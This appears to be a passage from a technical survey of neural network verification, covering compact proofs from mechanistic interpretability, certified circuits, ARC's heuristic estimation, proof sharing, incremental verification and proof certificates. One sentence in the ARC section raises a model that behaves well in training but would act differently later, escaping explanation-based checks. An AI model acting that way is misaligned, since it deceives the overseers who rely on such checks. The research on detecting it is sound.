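Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of the model from different random seeds. The copies have an average accuracy of 99.92%, and all work in much the same way. The attention path gives more weight to larger tokens, whatever the last token is. Increasing a token by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest token usually gets most of the weight. The output path then copies that token, because each token raises its own score most. The only exceptions are tokens below about 7, and fewer than one sequence in 5,000 has such a small maximum. The direct path and the order of the tokens hardly matter.

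The theorem is a lower bound on accuracy, such as "the network answers at least 95% of sequences correctly", which is weaker than a specification that covers every input. However, the proof works by showing that the network answers correctly on whole families of sequences and counting the sequences in them, and correctness on each family is a specification of the usual kind.

### How structure replaces enumeration

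The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. It needs no understanding, and the bound it gives is exact.

A second proof uses the division into three paths. Fix the last token and one wrong answer. At each position i, the head gives a weight wᵢ to the token there, and that token favours the wrong answer over the right one by some amount vᵢ, which is usually negative. The direct path adds a constant u. The wrong answer beats the right one when the weighted average of the vᵢ, plus u, is positive. Since the weights add up to 1, this is the same as

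w₁(v₁ + u) + w₂(v₂ + u) + … > 0.

The sum has a separate term for each position. Softmax, which produces the weights, divides them all by the same positive number, which doesn't change the sum's sign. Ignoring token order, we can therefore take the tokens other than the maximum and the last one and replace them all with the one that has the worst term. This can only move the sum closer to an error, so if the network is correct on every sequence with at most three distinct tokens (the maximum, the last token and one other), it is correct on every sequence.

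The number of cases now grows with the cube of the number of tokens, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It assumes the worst possible order of tokens, which is one reason its bound is below the true accuracy. It also counts a sequence as an error if the network fails on any of the simpler sequences that stand in for it, even if the network answers the original sequence correctly.

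The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all combinations of three tokens, and for this they need to use what the paths compute:

- Tokens well below the maximum get little attention, so the proof treats them as a group and assumes the worst attention and the worst output in that group. Suppose the maximum is 50, the last token is 20, one other position holds a 50, and the remaining two hold any tokens from 0 to 45. One check covers all 6,348 of these sequences.
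- The direct path contributes little, so the proof replaces its contribution with the worst case over all possible last tokens. It then doesn't need to consider the last token again when it checks the output path.
- The attention scores depend almost entirely on one number per token, its size. Some of the proofs compute this part exactly and only bound the rest.

Treating the parts separately can lose relations between them, just as a box does. Suppose we want the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only look at two variables at a time. Minimising f and g separately allows y to take a different value in each, which can put the result far below the true minimum. If g hardly depends on z, we can add its average over z to f before minimising, and then bound the small remainder. This trick alone raised the average bound of the basic sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

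The table compares five proofs, with accuracy bounds averaged over the 151 networks. The last column gives the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about structure are true, which measures how much the explanation leaves open. For brute force, this is one parameter for each of 64 scores on each of 16.8 million sequences.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy bound | Unexplained dimensions |
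|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Sub-cubic, attention matrices never multiplied out | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The cubic proof has by far the best trade-off between computation and the strength of the bound. It takes about a four-millionth of the computation and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof takes a sixteenth as much computation as the cubic proof but lowers the bound by another 25 points. Proofs that used still more of the explanation lowered the bound further without reducing the amount of computation, at least on a network this small. Their savings appear only in the formulas for how computation grows with the size of the network.

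Brute force soon becomes impossible for longer sequences. With 20 tokens, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof still gave an average accuracy bound of 88.4% in under two minutes. The true accuracy, estimated from samples, is 99.5%.

### Shorter proofs and better explanations

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each network. Strategies that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to give shorter proofs. The parts of the proof they could not shorten also matched the parts of the network they did not understand. For instance, they knew that the output path copies tokens, but not how it copies 64 different tokens through a vector of length 32. Every proof in the table therefore had to multiply out that path's matrices in full.

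More faithful explanations also tended to give tighter bounds. If attention depended on exactly one number per token, the matrix of attention scores would have rank one, meaning it would have only one nonzero singular value. In the trained networks, the first singular value was on average about 620 times the second, but the ratio varied between networks. Where the ratio was higher, the explanation was more accurate, and proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds.

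The second relationship is fairly weak. Even in the strategy that shows it most clearly, the ratio accounts for only 41% of the variation in the bound. The first finding also rests on less evidence than 102 strategies would suggest, because 100 of them are combinations of the same three choices. All 102 strategies apply to one task and one very small architecture.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because Gross and colleagues compare their proofs only with brute force. They don't compare them with a direct verifier that uses branch and bound, which computes bounds and splits cases. The experiment therefore shows that understanding a network can replace enumeration, but not that it works better than branch and bound.

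### Structureless noise

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies structureless noise as a key obstacle. This is the small, random-looking remainder left in a set of weights after the explanation has accounted for the main pattern. The remainder does little harm in practice, but a proof must allow for the worst case unless there is a reason to rule it out.

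The attention scores in Max-of-K come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the leading component from each and asked how much the remainder could change the difference between two tokens' attention scores. For one network, they compared the true answer with several bounds:

| Method | Largest change in the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders and look | 1.85 |
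| Bound the product row by row | 7.9 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 |
| Row-by-row bound applied to one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and takes very little time to compute.

On this scale, increasing a token by one raises its attention score by about 7. The true error of 1.85 is therefore too small to put two tokens in the wrong order. An error of 43 could reverse the order of tokens six apart, and an error of 2,732 is more than six times the range from token 0 to token 63. The bounds that take less compute are valid but guarantee little or nothing about the output.

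Multiplying together the maximum stretch of each matrix gives a loose bound unless the directions of greatest stretch line up, as with the Lipschitz bounds in the previous section. These directions almost never line up in random-looking remainders, but proving this for particular weights may require multiplying out the matrices, which the proof was meant to avoid.

With only four matrices, the product of singular values is already 23 times too large. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many deep networks there is no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, an explanation could be correct in every important respect and still not lead to a short proof.

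### Networks that combine permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied compact proofs to a task that other researchers had already tried to explain. A permutation rearranges a list, and a list of five objects has 120 permutations. Given any of the 14,400 possible pairs of permutations x and y, the network has to output their product, which is the single permutation equivalent to doing both in turn.

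They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer and found, in the weights, sets of vectors that each permutation only reorders. In the main example, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each hidden neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from such a set. When all the pairs are present, the score for a candidate answer z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x. For the correct answer, z = xy, this is always the permutation that leaves everything in place.

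A network with exactly this structure has the same margin on all 14,400 pairs, so running it on one pair settles them all. A trained network has the structure only approximately. The verifier therefore works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that has the structure exactly.
2. Run the idealised network once to find its margin.
3. For each pair, bound how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones in favour of a wrong answer.
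4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this bound.

This is the transfer rule applied to one pair at a time, with a combined bound in place of 2δ. A false explanation makes the difference large and the guarantee weak, but it cannot make the guarantee false, because step 3 measures the difference from the real weights.

The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. Of the 100 networks, it proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 and proved nothing for about half.

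Wu and colleagues then inspected the failed proofs and found that the explanation did not fit many of the networks, because some of the pairs of vectors were missing or a quantity that should have been the same for every neuron varied. Excluding these networks raises the average bound from 50.4% to 91.7% over the remaining 55, which implies that the bounds for the other 45 were close to zero.

An earlier explanation did worse. It holds that each neuron's weights are nearly constant over certain families of permutations, called cosets. This is true of the networks, but it doesn't explain how the neurons work together. When Wu and colleagues turned this explanation into a verifier, the verifier proved a bound of 0% for all 100 networks.

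The original evidence for the coset explanation included interventions, in which researchers change part of a network and observe the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the explanation cannot be correct, and the results still appeared to support it. A tight proof is stronger evidence than such an intervention, but a failed proof doesn't refute an explanation, since the bounds derived from the explanation may be too pessimistic.

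*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of mechanistic explanations, where the tightness of the bound measures accuracy and the length of the proof measures simplicity. At present, this is a more realistic use for them than saving computation. The verifier for permutations was only three times as fast as trying every input, not counting the months of research that produced the explanation.

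### Circuits that a verifier certifies

Both studies relied on people to work out the explanation. Automated methods can find a circuit in less than a second, but they usually test it only on sampled inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses α,β-CROWN to prove that a circuit matches the network over a whole region of inputs.

An ordinary verifier accepts one network at a time, so the method joins the full network to a copy of the circuit. Both parts receive the same input, and the verifier checks that their scores never differ by more than δ. This bound is the first of the two facts that the transfer rule requires. The search for a small circuit works like the Coarsen method for activation patterns. It starts with the full network, removes one component at a time, and restores a component if the verifier cannot prove the bound without it.

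The components are single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images). For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with sampled inputs instead of the verifier. The table gives averages over 100 circuits per dataset.

| Dataset | Time, sampled | Time, certified | Components, sampled | Components, certified | Sampled circuits robust over the region |
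|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| GTSRB | 0.1 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

All the certified circuits match the network over the region by construction. On MNIST, certifying circuits took about 2,000 times as long as finding them by sampling, and the certified circuits had only three more neurons. Four out of five sampled circuits failed to match the network over the region, so a circuit that fits the samples is poor evidence of what the network does between them.

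Holding the remaining components at zero is somewhat arbitrary, because the full network may never produce those values together. In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues required the circuit to keep giving nearly the same scores when the other components were set to any values they can take for inputs in the region. On CIFAR-10, circuits that met this condition had 65.6 filters on average and took an hour and a half to find.

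The search doesn't always find the smallest possible circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a network uses "exclusive or" to combine three components, one that computes x₂ and two that each compute x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it correct. They prove this cannot happen if adding components to a valid circuit always leaves it valid, and give conditions under which that holds.

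Certifying a circuit does not reduce the computation needed to prove a single specification. The query covers the entire network plus a copy of the circuit, so it contains more neurons than a direct proof would, and the search repeats the query for every component. Proving the output guarantee then still requires showing that the circuit's margin exceeds 2δ, which these experiments did not include. Certification reduces total computation only if the same circuit is reused for many specifications on the same region, with each later proof involving only the circuit.

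The method is also limited by its verifier, α,β-CROWN. A network that α,β-CROWN cannot verify directly is unlikely to become easier to verify when joined to a copy of part of itself. All four datasets consist of small images, and the networks come from the usual verification benchmarks.

### Replacing proof with estimation

Structureless noise is a problem because a proof must allow for the worst case. Suppose 10,000 errors, each of size 0.01, add up in a score. They total 100 in the worst case, but typically only about 1 if their signs are independent and random. Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees about the typical case might avoid the problem.

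The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made this its main line of research. It wants heuristic explanations, which an algorithm can use to estimate how a network behaves without proving anything. The algorithm treats quantities as independent unless the explanation gives a reason why they are related.

In the two-neuron example from the section on bounds, a missing fact leads to a wrong estimate, whereas in a proof it would lead to "unknown". Both h₁ and h₂ equal ReLU(x), and the output is h₁ − h₂ + 0.5. Let x follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An estimator that treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, and their difference as normally distributed, gives a probability of about 27% that the output is negative. If the explanation adds that h₁ and h₂ are always equal, the estimate falls to zero, which is correct.

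Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a reason to accept this. The aim is to estimate the probability of rare, catastrophic outputs. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing a catastrophic output by running the network would take about 10¹⁸ samples. An algorithm that uses the independence can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

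ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. An explanation may be as long and unreadable as the network's list of weights, provided an algorithm can use it. This removes one obstacle to explaining large models, since nobody has to describe every part in terms people can understand.

Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same amount of time. The algorithm has to derive the estimate from the network's structure. If it runs a network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time, it may not assume that other inputs give 1 unless the explanation provides a reason. The full statement also requires accurate estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation could otherwise just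 state the answer to a single question.

The algorithm doesn't have to check that the explanation is true, so a false explanation can produce a false estimate, whereas in the permutation study it could only weaken the bound. ARC argues that this risk is acceptable if the explanation is built up alongside training by a process that is accurate on average. The result is still a probability estimate, so it cannot establish that every input in A gives an output in B.

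The most complete result so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of fully connected networks on normally distributed inputs without running the network on any inputs. Their algorithm passes a description of the distribution from layer to layer, much as a verifier passes a box. It describes the distribution by its means, its covariances and, for more accuracy, higher-order terms that measure how far it is from normal. The algorithm drops whatever this description leaves out, whereas a verifier would have to bound it.

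For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the algorithm provably takes less time than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the required accuracy is high enough. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for rare events, the algorithm's relative error was sometimes below 30% at probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect with a similar amount of arithmetic. It often took longer to run than sampling because its code was unoptimised.

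The algorithm depends on the weights being random. Training creates specific relations between neurons, which make some higher-order terms important that are negligible in a random network. ARC hopes to use an explanation to identify which of these terms to track, but it describes this step as much harder than the one it has completed. In 2025 it reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

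Results on trained language models are less encouraging. Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes experiments on small transformers in which a method inspired by heuristic explanations estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling, but not better than methods that search for inputs that cause those outputs. The models had one to four layers (Hilton, 2025, *Low probability estimation*).

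Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the plan still needs estimators for trained networks, tools that recognise structure as training adds it to the weights, and a way to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to a chatbot, whose distribution nobody can write down. The discussion in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* adds that if a model behaves well in training but would act differently later, the structure responsible may not affect its training performance, so a search for explanations that concentrates on performance could miss it. A participant who has since returned to ARC replied that the organisation has much clearer answers in 2026 than it had in 2025. ARC's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

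### How far mechanistic understanding reaches

Gross and colleagues say that scaling their proofs to larger models depends largely on whether interpretability scales. Recent reports on large language models give conflicting evidence about whether it does.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that most individual neurons are understandable. The standard view was that a typical neuron mixes several unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. In November, Anthropic researchers similarly found in "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

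If this is right, explanations are easier to find, because researchers can start from the neurons and don't first have to look for better units. But a proof also needs to capture how the neurons combine. The coset explanation described every neuron in the permutation networks correctly but didn't capture this, so the bound it gave was 0%.

A proof would also have to bound the worst-case effects of the unexplained neurons. If 10% of a 10,000-neuron layer is unexplained, that means bounding the effects of 1,000 neurons, and the same applies to every later layer. A neuron with one main function can also have minor ones. The transfer rule requires a number δ that holds for every input in the region, but a label such as "mentions of Paris" doesn't limit how large those other effects can be.

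Jack Lindsey's "Interpretability team priorities update" of December 2026 is more direct evidence about complete explanations. Anthropic's interpretability team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, and it moved its focus to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. This is consistent with Cammarata, since most neurons could have a clear meaning while the computation they carry out together remains unexplained. For compact proofs, failing to explain that joint computation is a more serious problem than having neurons without a clear meaning.

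There is also no agreed standard for when an explanation is correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that an intuitive explanation can fit a model's behaviour without matching its internal computation, and that several explanations may fit equally well. The transfer rule requires only a proved bound on the difference in scores, so it can be used even if the explanation isn't the only one or doesn't describe the real mechanism.

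Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases monitors on them, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These translations can alert people to a problem, but they come with no bound on their error, so a proof cannot use them as lemmas.

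## Reuse, checking and cost compared with direct verification

A proof through an intermediate fact involves work that a direct proof avoids. Let F be the time to find S, P₁ the time to prove A ⇒ S, and P₂ the time to prove S ⇒ B. Attempts sometimes fail, so let R be the expected time for repairs, which is the chance of a failure times the time needed to recover from it. If a direct proof takes time D, the intermediate fact saves time on a single specification when

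F + P₁ + P₂ + R < D.

F can be large. Certifying one circuit in a small MNIST network, for example, took about ten minutes. But S ⇒ B doesn't mention the input condition, so n specifications with the same output condition can share one S and one proof of S ⇒ B. The condition then becomes

F + P₂ + n(P₁ + R) < nD, or n > (F + P₂) / (D − P₁ − R).

Suppose finding S takes 60 minutes, proving S ⇒ B takes 30, and each attempt at A ⇒ S takes 4, while a direct proof takes 10. If one attempt in five fails and the user then runs the direct proof, this adds an average of R = 2 minutes per specification. The break-even point is 90 / (10 − 4 − 2) = 22.5, so the method takes less total time than direct proof when there are at least 23 specifications. For 100 specifications, it takes 690 minutes instead of 1,000.

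The result is very sensitive to the failure rate. If half the attempts fail, R is 5 minutes and the method needs 91 specifications to save time overall. If 60% fail, each specification takes 10 minutes with either method, and the user never recovers the initial 90 minutes.

When a direct proof doesn't fit in memory, D is effectively infinite and a single specification is enough. Most of CoVeNN's gains on large residual networks came from such cases.

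### One fact for many nearby inputs

Robustness to patches is a natural case for sharing. The attacker may give the pixels in a 2 × 2 square any values and may place the square anywhere. A 28 × 28 image has 729 possible positions, so there are 729 input conditions, and all of them require the same label. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, prove them together:

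1. Search for the largest ε at which the verifier can prove that changing every pixel by up to ε leaves the label unchanged.
2. Draw a box around the resulting values at a hidden layer, and scale it until the verifier can prove that every point in it gives the right label. This box, called a template, is S.
3. For each patch position, compute bounds up to that layer. If they lie inside the template, the proof is complete.
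4. If they don't, continue the ordinary proof from that layer.

Step 4 keeps repairs short because the ordinary proof needs the same bounds anyway. A failed match wastes only the time spent comparing two boxes, and the method still proves everything the verifier could prove alone.

A patch can turn a black pixel white, so its inputs usually lie outside the region in step 1, but their hidden values often still lie inside the template. On an MNIST network with templates at the second and third layers, 94.1% of the patches matched, and the time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. Using four templates raised the match rate only to 95.0% and increased the time to 3.49 seconds, longer than without templates. Across the networks tested, the speed-up was 1.2 to 2 times for patches and 1.6 to 2.9 times for small changes in rotation, contrast and brightness. Fischer and colleagues expect less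 benefit on convolutional networks, where a change to one part of the image takes several layers to spread to the rest.

A match at an earlier layer saves more work, but early layers have far fewer matches. In a network with seven equally demanding layers, a match after layer 2 saves five sevenths of the work, and a match after layer 5 saves two sevenths. If making and checking templates adds 10% to the total time, 14% of the inputs must match at layer 2 for the method to break even, or 35% at layer 5.

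Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, explain this through unstable neurons. If one box contains another, every neuron that is unstable in the smaller box is also unstable in the larger one. So if a template covers many input changes, any neuron that one of those changes makes unstable is also unstable in the template. When different changes make different neurons unstable, the template has so many unstable neurons that the verifier can no longer prove S ⇒ B.

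Das and colleagues measured the effect in 48 configurations, with 750,000 verification problems for each network. The problems came from tools that prove robustness to changes in a few pixels. A fixed policy of using one template at layers 2 and 3 made verification anywhere from 1.91 times faster to 14% slower. Their own tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample problems per image to estimate the match rate, then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses none. It was up to 2.10 times faster than verification without templates and on average 1.13 times faster than the fixed policy. Where templates could not help, FastCert was 1.6% slower on average, compared with 10.1% for the fixed policy.

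The share of problems that matched a template depended heavily on how the network was trained. It was nearly 99% on an MNIST network trained to resist patches and zero on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. A high match rate doesn't guarantee a large speedup. On one MNIST network with adversarial training, 88.7% of the problems matched, but verification was only 1.17 times faster, probably because the matches came in late layers.

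All these tests use fast, incomplete verifiers that make one pass through the network. Proofs that need branch and bound take much longer, so skipping part of one could save more time, but these experiments don't measure that.

### Reuse in direct verifiers

Direct verifiers can also lower D by sharing work between specifications. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save the combinations of neuron states that one search has ruled out and reuse them in later searches. Such a combination, called a conflict, stays valid for a later problem on the same network if the new input region lies inside the old one and the new set of forbidden outputs lies inside the old set.

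One application is finding the largest ε at which an image is robust. A conflict found at ε = 0.1 also holds at 0.05 but may not hold at 0.2. Reusing conflicts cut the verifier Marabou's average time per image from 316 seconds to 234 and raised the number of images it finished from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

The gain was larger when the verifier divided an input region in two and passed the conflicts on to both halves. On 491 problems about a spacecraft docking system, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. Elsaleh and colleagues excluded another 189 problems that needed no division and so could not benefit. The third task was to find a small set of input features that determines a traffic sign's label. The final sets were almost the same size with and without reuse.

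A fair test of intermediate facts on many specifications would therefore have to compare them with a direct verifier that also reuses its work.

### What survives an update

Developers often change a network after verifying it, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits to make it run faster. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the tree of case splits from the old network's proof. The final cases in this tree cover every possibility for any network with the same arrangement of neurons, whatever its weights. IVAN starts from these cases and proves each one again with the new weights, so it never relies on a fact about the old network.

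IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bounds and favours the neurons whose splits helped most. In the paper's small example, this reduces the number of bound computations from nine to three. The table shows IVAN's speedup over verification from scratch.

| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.1 | 1.7 |
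| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, wide convolutional | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 3.2 | 1.3 |

Eight-bit weights differ more from the originals, so the old tree fits the new network less well. The largest speedup on a single MNIST problem was 43 times, from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 seconds. Easy problems became slightly slower, but they account for little of the total time.

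For updates to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues prove a bound on how much the weights can change with the old tree still proving the specification. Suppose the old proof guaranteed a margin of at least m between two scores, and the vector entering the last layer is never longer than H. If the matrix of weight changes has Frobenius norm δ, the margin changes by at most √2·δ·H. The old tree therefore still proves the specification without further splits when δ ≤ m / (√2·H). With m = 0.5 and H = 10, δ can be up to about 0.035.

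One advantage of intermediate facts is that an update may affect only half of the proof. If developers retrain only the layers after the cut, the proof of A ⇒ S remains valid, and they only have to prove S ⇒ B again. If they change only the layers before the cut, the proof of S ⇒ B remains valid for every specification that uses it. Storing all the weights with fewer bits invalidates both proofs, but the old S may still work, which would save the search for a new one.

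Whether S still holds after an update depends on how loose its bounds are. In the earlier worked example, S required a to be in [2, 4] and b to be in [0, 1]. Suppose an update changes the first neuron from ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to ReLU(1.1x₁ − x₂). Then a ranges from 2.1 to 4.2, so A ⇒ S is false. But the proof that y₁ > y₂ does not use the upper limit on a. The weaker fact "a is at least 2 and b is at most 1" proves the same guarantee and still holds after the update.

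Activation patterns are more fragile, because A ⇒ S fails if even one listed neuron changes state for one input in A. The conflicts from Elsaleh and colleagues also apply only while the network's weights stay the same. If the network is retrained from scratch, a neuron in a given position may do something entirely different, and the search for S has to start again.

### Certificates for proofs

A user can check a counterexample by running the network, but has to trust a verifier that reports there is none. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) therefore made the verifier Marabou record a certificate that a simpler program can check.

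Their example is a network that computes f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and then y = ReLU(−2f₁). The task is to prove that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is in [2, 3] and x₂ is in [−1, 1]. The certificate is a tree with three final cases:

- If the first neuron is off, x₁ − x₂ must be at most 0, but the input ranges make it at least 1.
- If the first neuron is on and the second is off, y is 0, which is below 0.25.
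- If both neurons are on, −2(x₁ − x₂) must be at least 0, but it is at most −2.

For each case, the certificate contains either the Farkas coefficients of a contradiction, as in the earlier interpolant example, or a variable whose bounds already conflict. The checker only multiplies, adds and confirms that the cases cover every possibility. On the ACAS Xu networks, recording certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than finding the proof.

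The tree can also contain lemmas. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), each lemma records a new bound and the bound that justifies it. For example, an upper bound of 0 on a ReLU's input justifies an upper bound of 0 on its output. A lemma can be used in every case below it in the tree. The method in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) merges certified bounds from two branches into a lemma for the case they came from, so other parts of the search can use it.

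A certificate for a decomposed proof consists of a certificate for A ⇒ S, another for S ⇒ B, and a check that both refer to the same S. Different verifiers can produce the two certificates, and users need to check the one for S ⇒ B only once, however many specifications share it.

The checker may also have faults. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's checker is part of the verifier and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect both the proof and the check. The method in *Incremental Certificate Learning* checks certificates with exact fractions instead. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first proven-correct checker for network verification, and argues that a checker is worthwhile only if it is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees.

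### Proofs about a smaller network

Certificates can be very large because they contain the whole search tree, and recording them can require switching off some of the verifier's optimisations. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes shortening certificates by merging neurons to make a smaller network. One proof shows that the smaller network satisfies the specification, and another shows that the original must then satisfy it too. The intermediate fact is about how the two networks are related, as in the transfer rule for circuits.

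Merging neurons has to allow for everything the original neurons could do, which is easy to get wrong. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) gives an example in which two hidden neurons each pass on the input 1 and the output adds them to give 2. If we replace the two neurons with one and keep the outgoing weight of 1, the output is 1, so a proof about the smaller network would not be valid for the original. The outgoing weight has to be multiplied by the number of merged neurons.

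When the original weights differ, their method uses an interval for the new weight. In one of their networks, the weights between two pairs of neurons are 7, 8, 10 and 11. After each pair is merged, the new weight can be anything from 14 to 22. On ACAS Xu, merging more neurons made the analysis faster but the output range wider. The range also depended on which neurons they merged, and they don't know the best way to choose them.

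Elboher and colleagues instead remove neurons with similar ranges and add their possible contribution to the next layer as an interval. For example, suppose two neurons' outputs both lie between 0.9 and 1.0, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Together they contribute between 0.8 and 1.1, so the smaller network adds the interval [0.8, 1.1] in their place. Interval arithmetic alone justifies this step, so proving that the smaller network bounds the original needs no case splits.

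Elboher and colleagues' procedure first runs a verifier without recording a proof. If the small network satisfies the specification, the procedure produces both certificates. If the verifier finds a counterexample that doesn't work on the original network, the procedure restores some detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and report no measurements, so it is unknown how much shorter the certificates become.

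### Real numbers and floating-point code

Even a checked certificate usually applies to a network that computes with real numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), so the result of a layer depends on the order in which the software adds its terms. Manino and colleagues point out that the usual file format for networks, ONNX, doesn't record enough detail to determine that order.

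Rounding can break a decomposed proof at the cut. Even if A ⇒ S holds in exact arithmetic, the running network may produce a hidden value slightly outside S, where the proof of S ⇒ B doesn't apply. If we can show that rounding in the front half changes each hidden value by at most e, we can widen S by e and prove that the wider set implies B, with enough margin left for rounding in the back half. This works when S is a box, but an activation pattern leaves no room for rounding error, because a neuron whose exact value is 0.000000001 may be inactive when the code runs.

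Splitting the network may also help tools that verify the code directly, since Manino and colleagues found that current tools cannot reliably handle more than one layer at a time. A chain of bounds, one per layer, would give these tools smaller problems to solve, but a single wrong verdict would invalidate the chain.

### From a network to a whole system

An output guarantee is often a step in a larger proof. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) connects Marabou to Agda, an interactive theorem prover (a program that checks proofs people write in a formal language). The user states a property of the network once, and the Vehicle tool translates it for both programs.

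Their example is a car on a straight road that extends 3 units to either side of the centre line. A cross-wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. From the current reading x and the previous reading y, a network c computes how much to change the car's sideways velocity. Marabou proves that

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

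The Agda proof needs only this fact about the network. When we substitute it into the car's equations of motion to get the next position, the old positions cancel, leaving twice the latest sensor error (at most 0.5), the previous sensor error (at most 0.25), the network's deviation (less than 1.25) and the change in the wind (at most 1). These add up to less than 3, so the car is still on the road. Its next sensor reading is then within 3.25, so the same argument applies at every later step.

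The network has more than 20,000 neurons, while earlier proofs in theorem provers covered networks with only 10 or 20. Daggitt and colleagues admit that the problem is easy and the network far larger than necessary. The result still shows that a theorem prover can use a fact about a large network without storing or analysing its weights.

Vehicle caches Marabou's result so that Agda can recheck the larger argument without rerunning Marabou. It also stores a hash of the network file to detect changes to it. However, Agda accepts Marabou's answer without checking a certificate, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* lists adding a certified checker to Vehicle as future work. The proof also uses exact fractions, so it doesn't cover the differences between real and floating-point arithmetic.

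### Choosing between the two

The table compares a direct proof by branch and bound with a proof through an intermediate fact.

| | Direct verification | Intermediate fact |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Complete for ReLU networks, given enough time and memory | Incomplete, unless the method keeps improving S or returns to a direct proof |
| Counterexamples | Real inputs that violate the specification | Real inputs that violate S but may be harmless, or hidden values that no input may produce |
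| Time | Can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons in the whole network | Can grow exponentially within each half, plus the search for S and any repairs |
| Memory | Must hold the whole network and its bounds | Can hold one part at a time |
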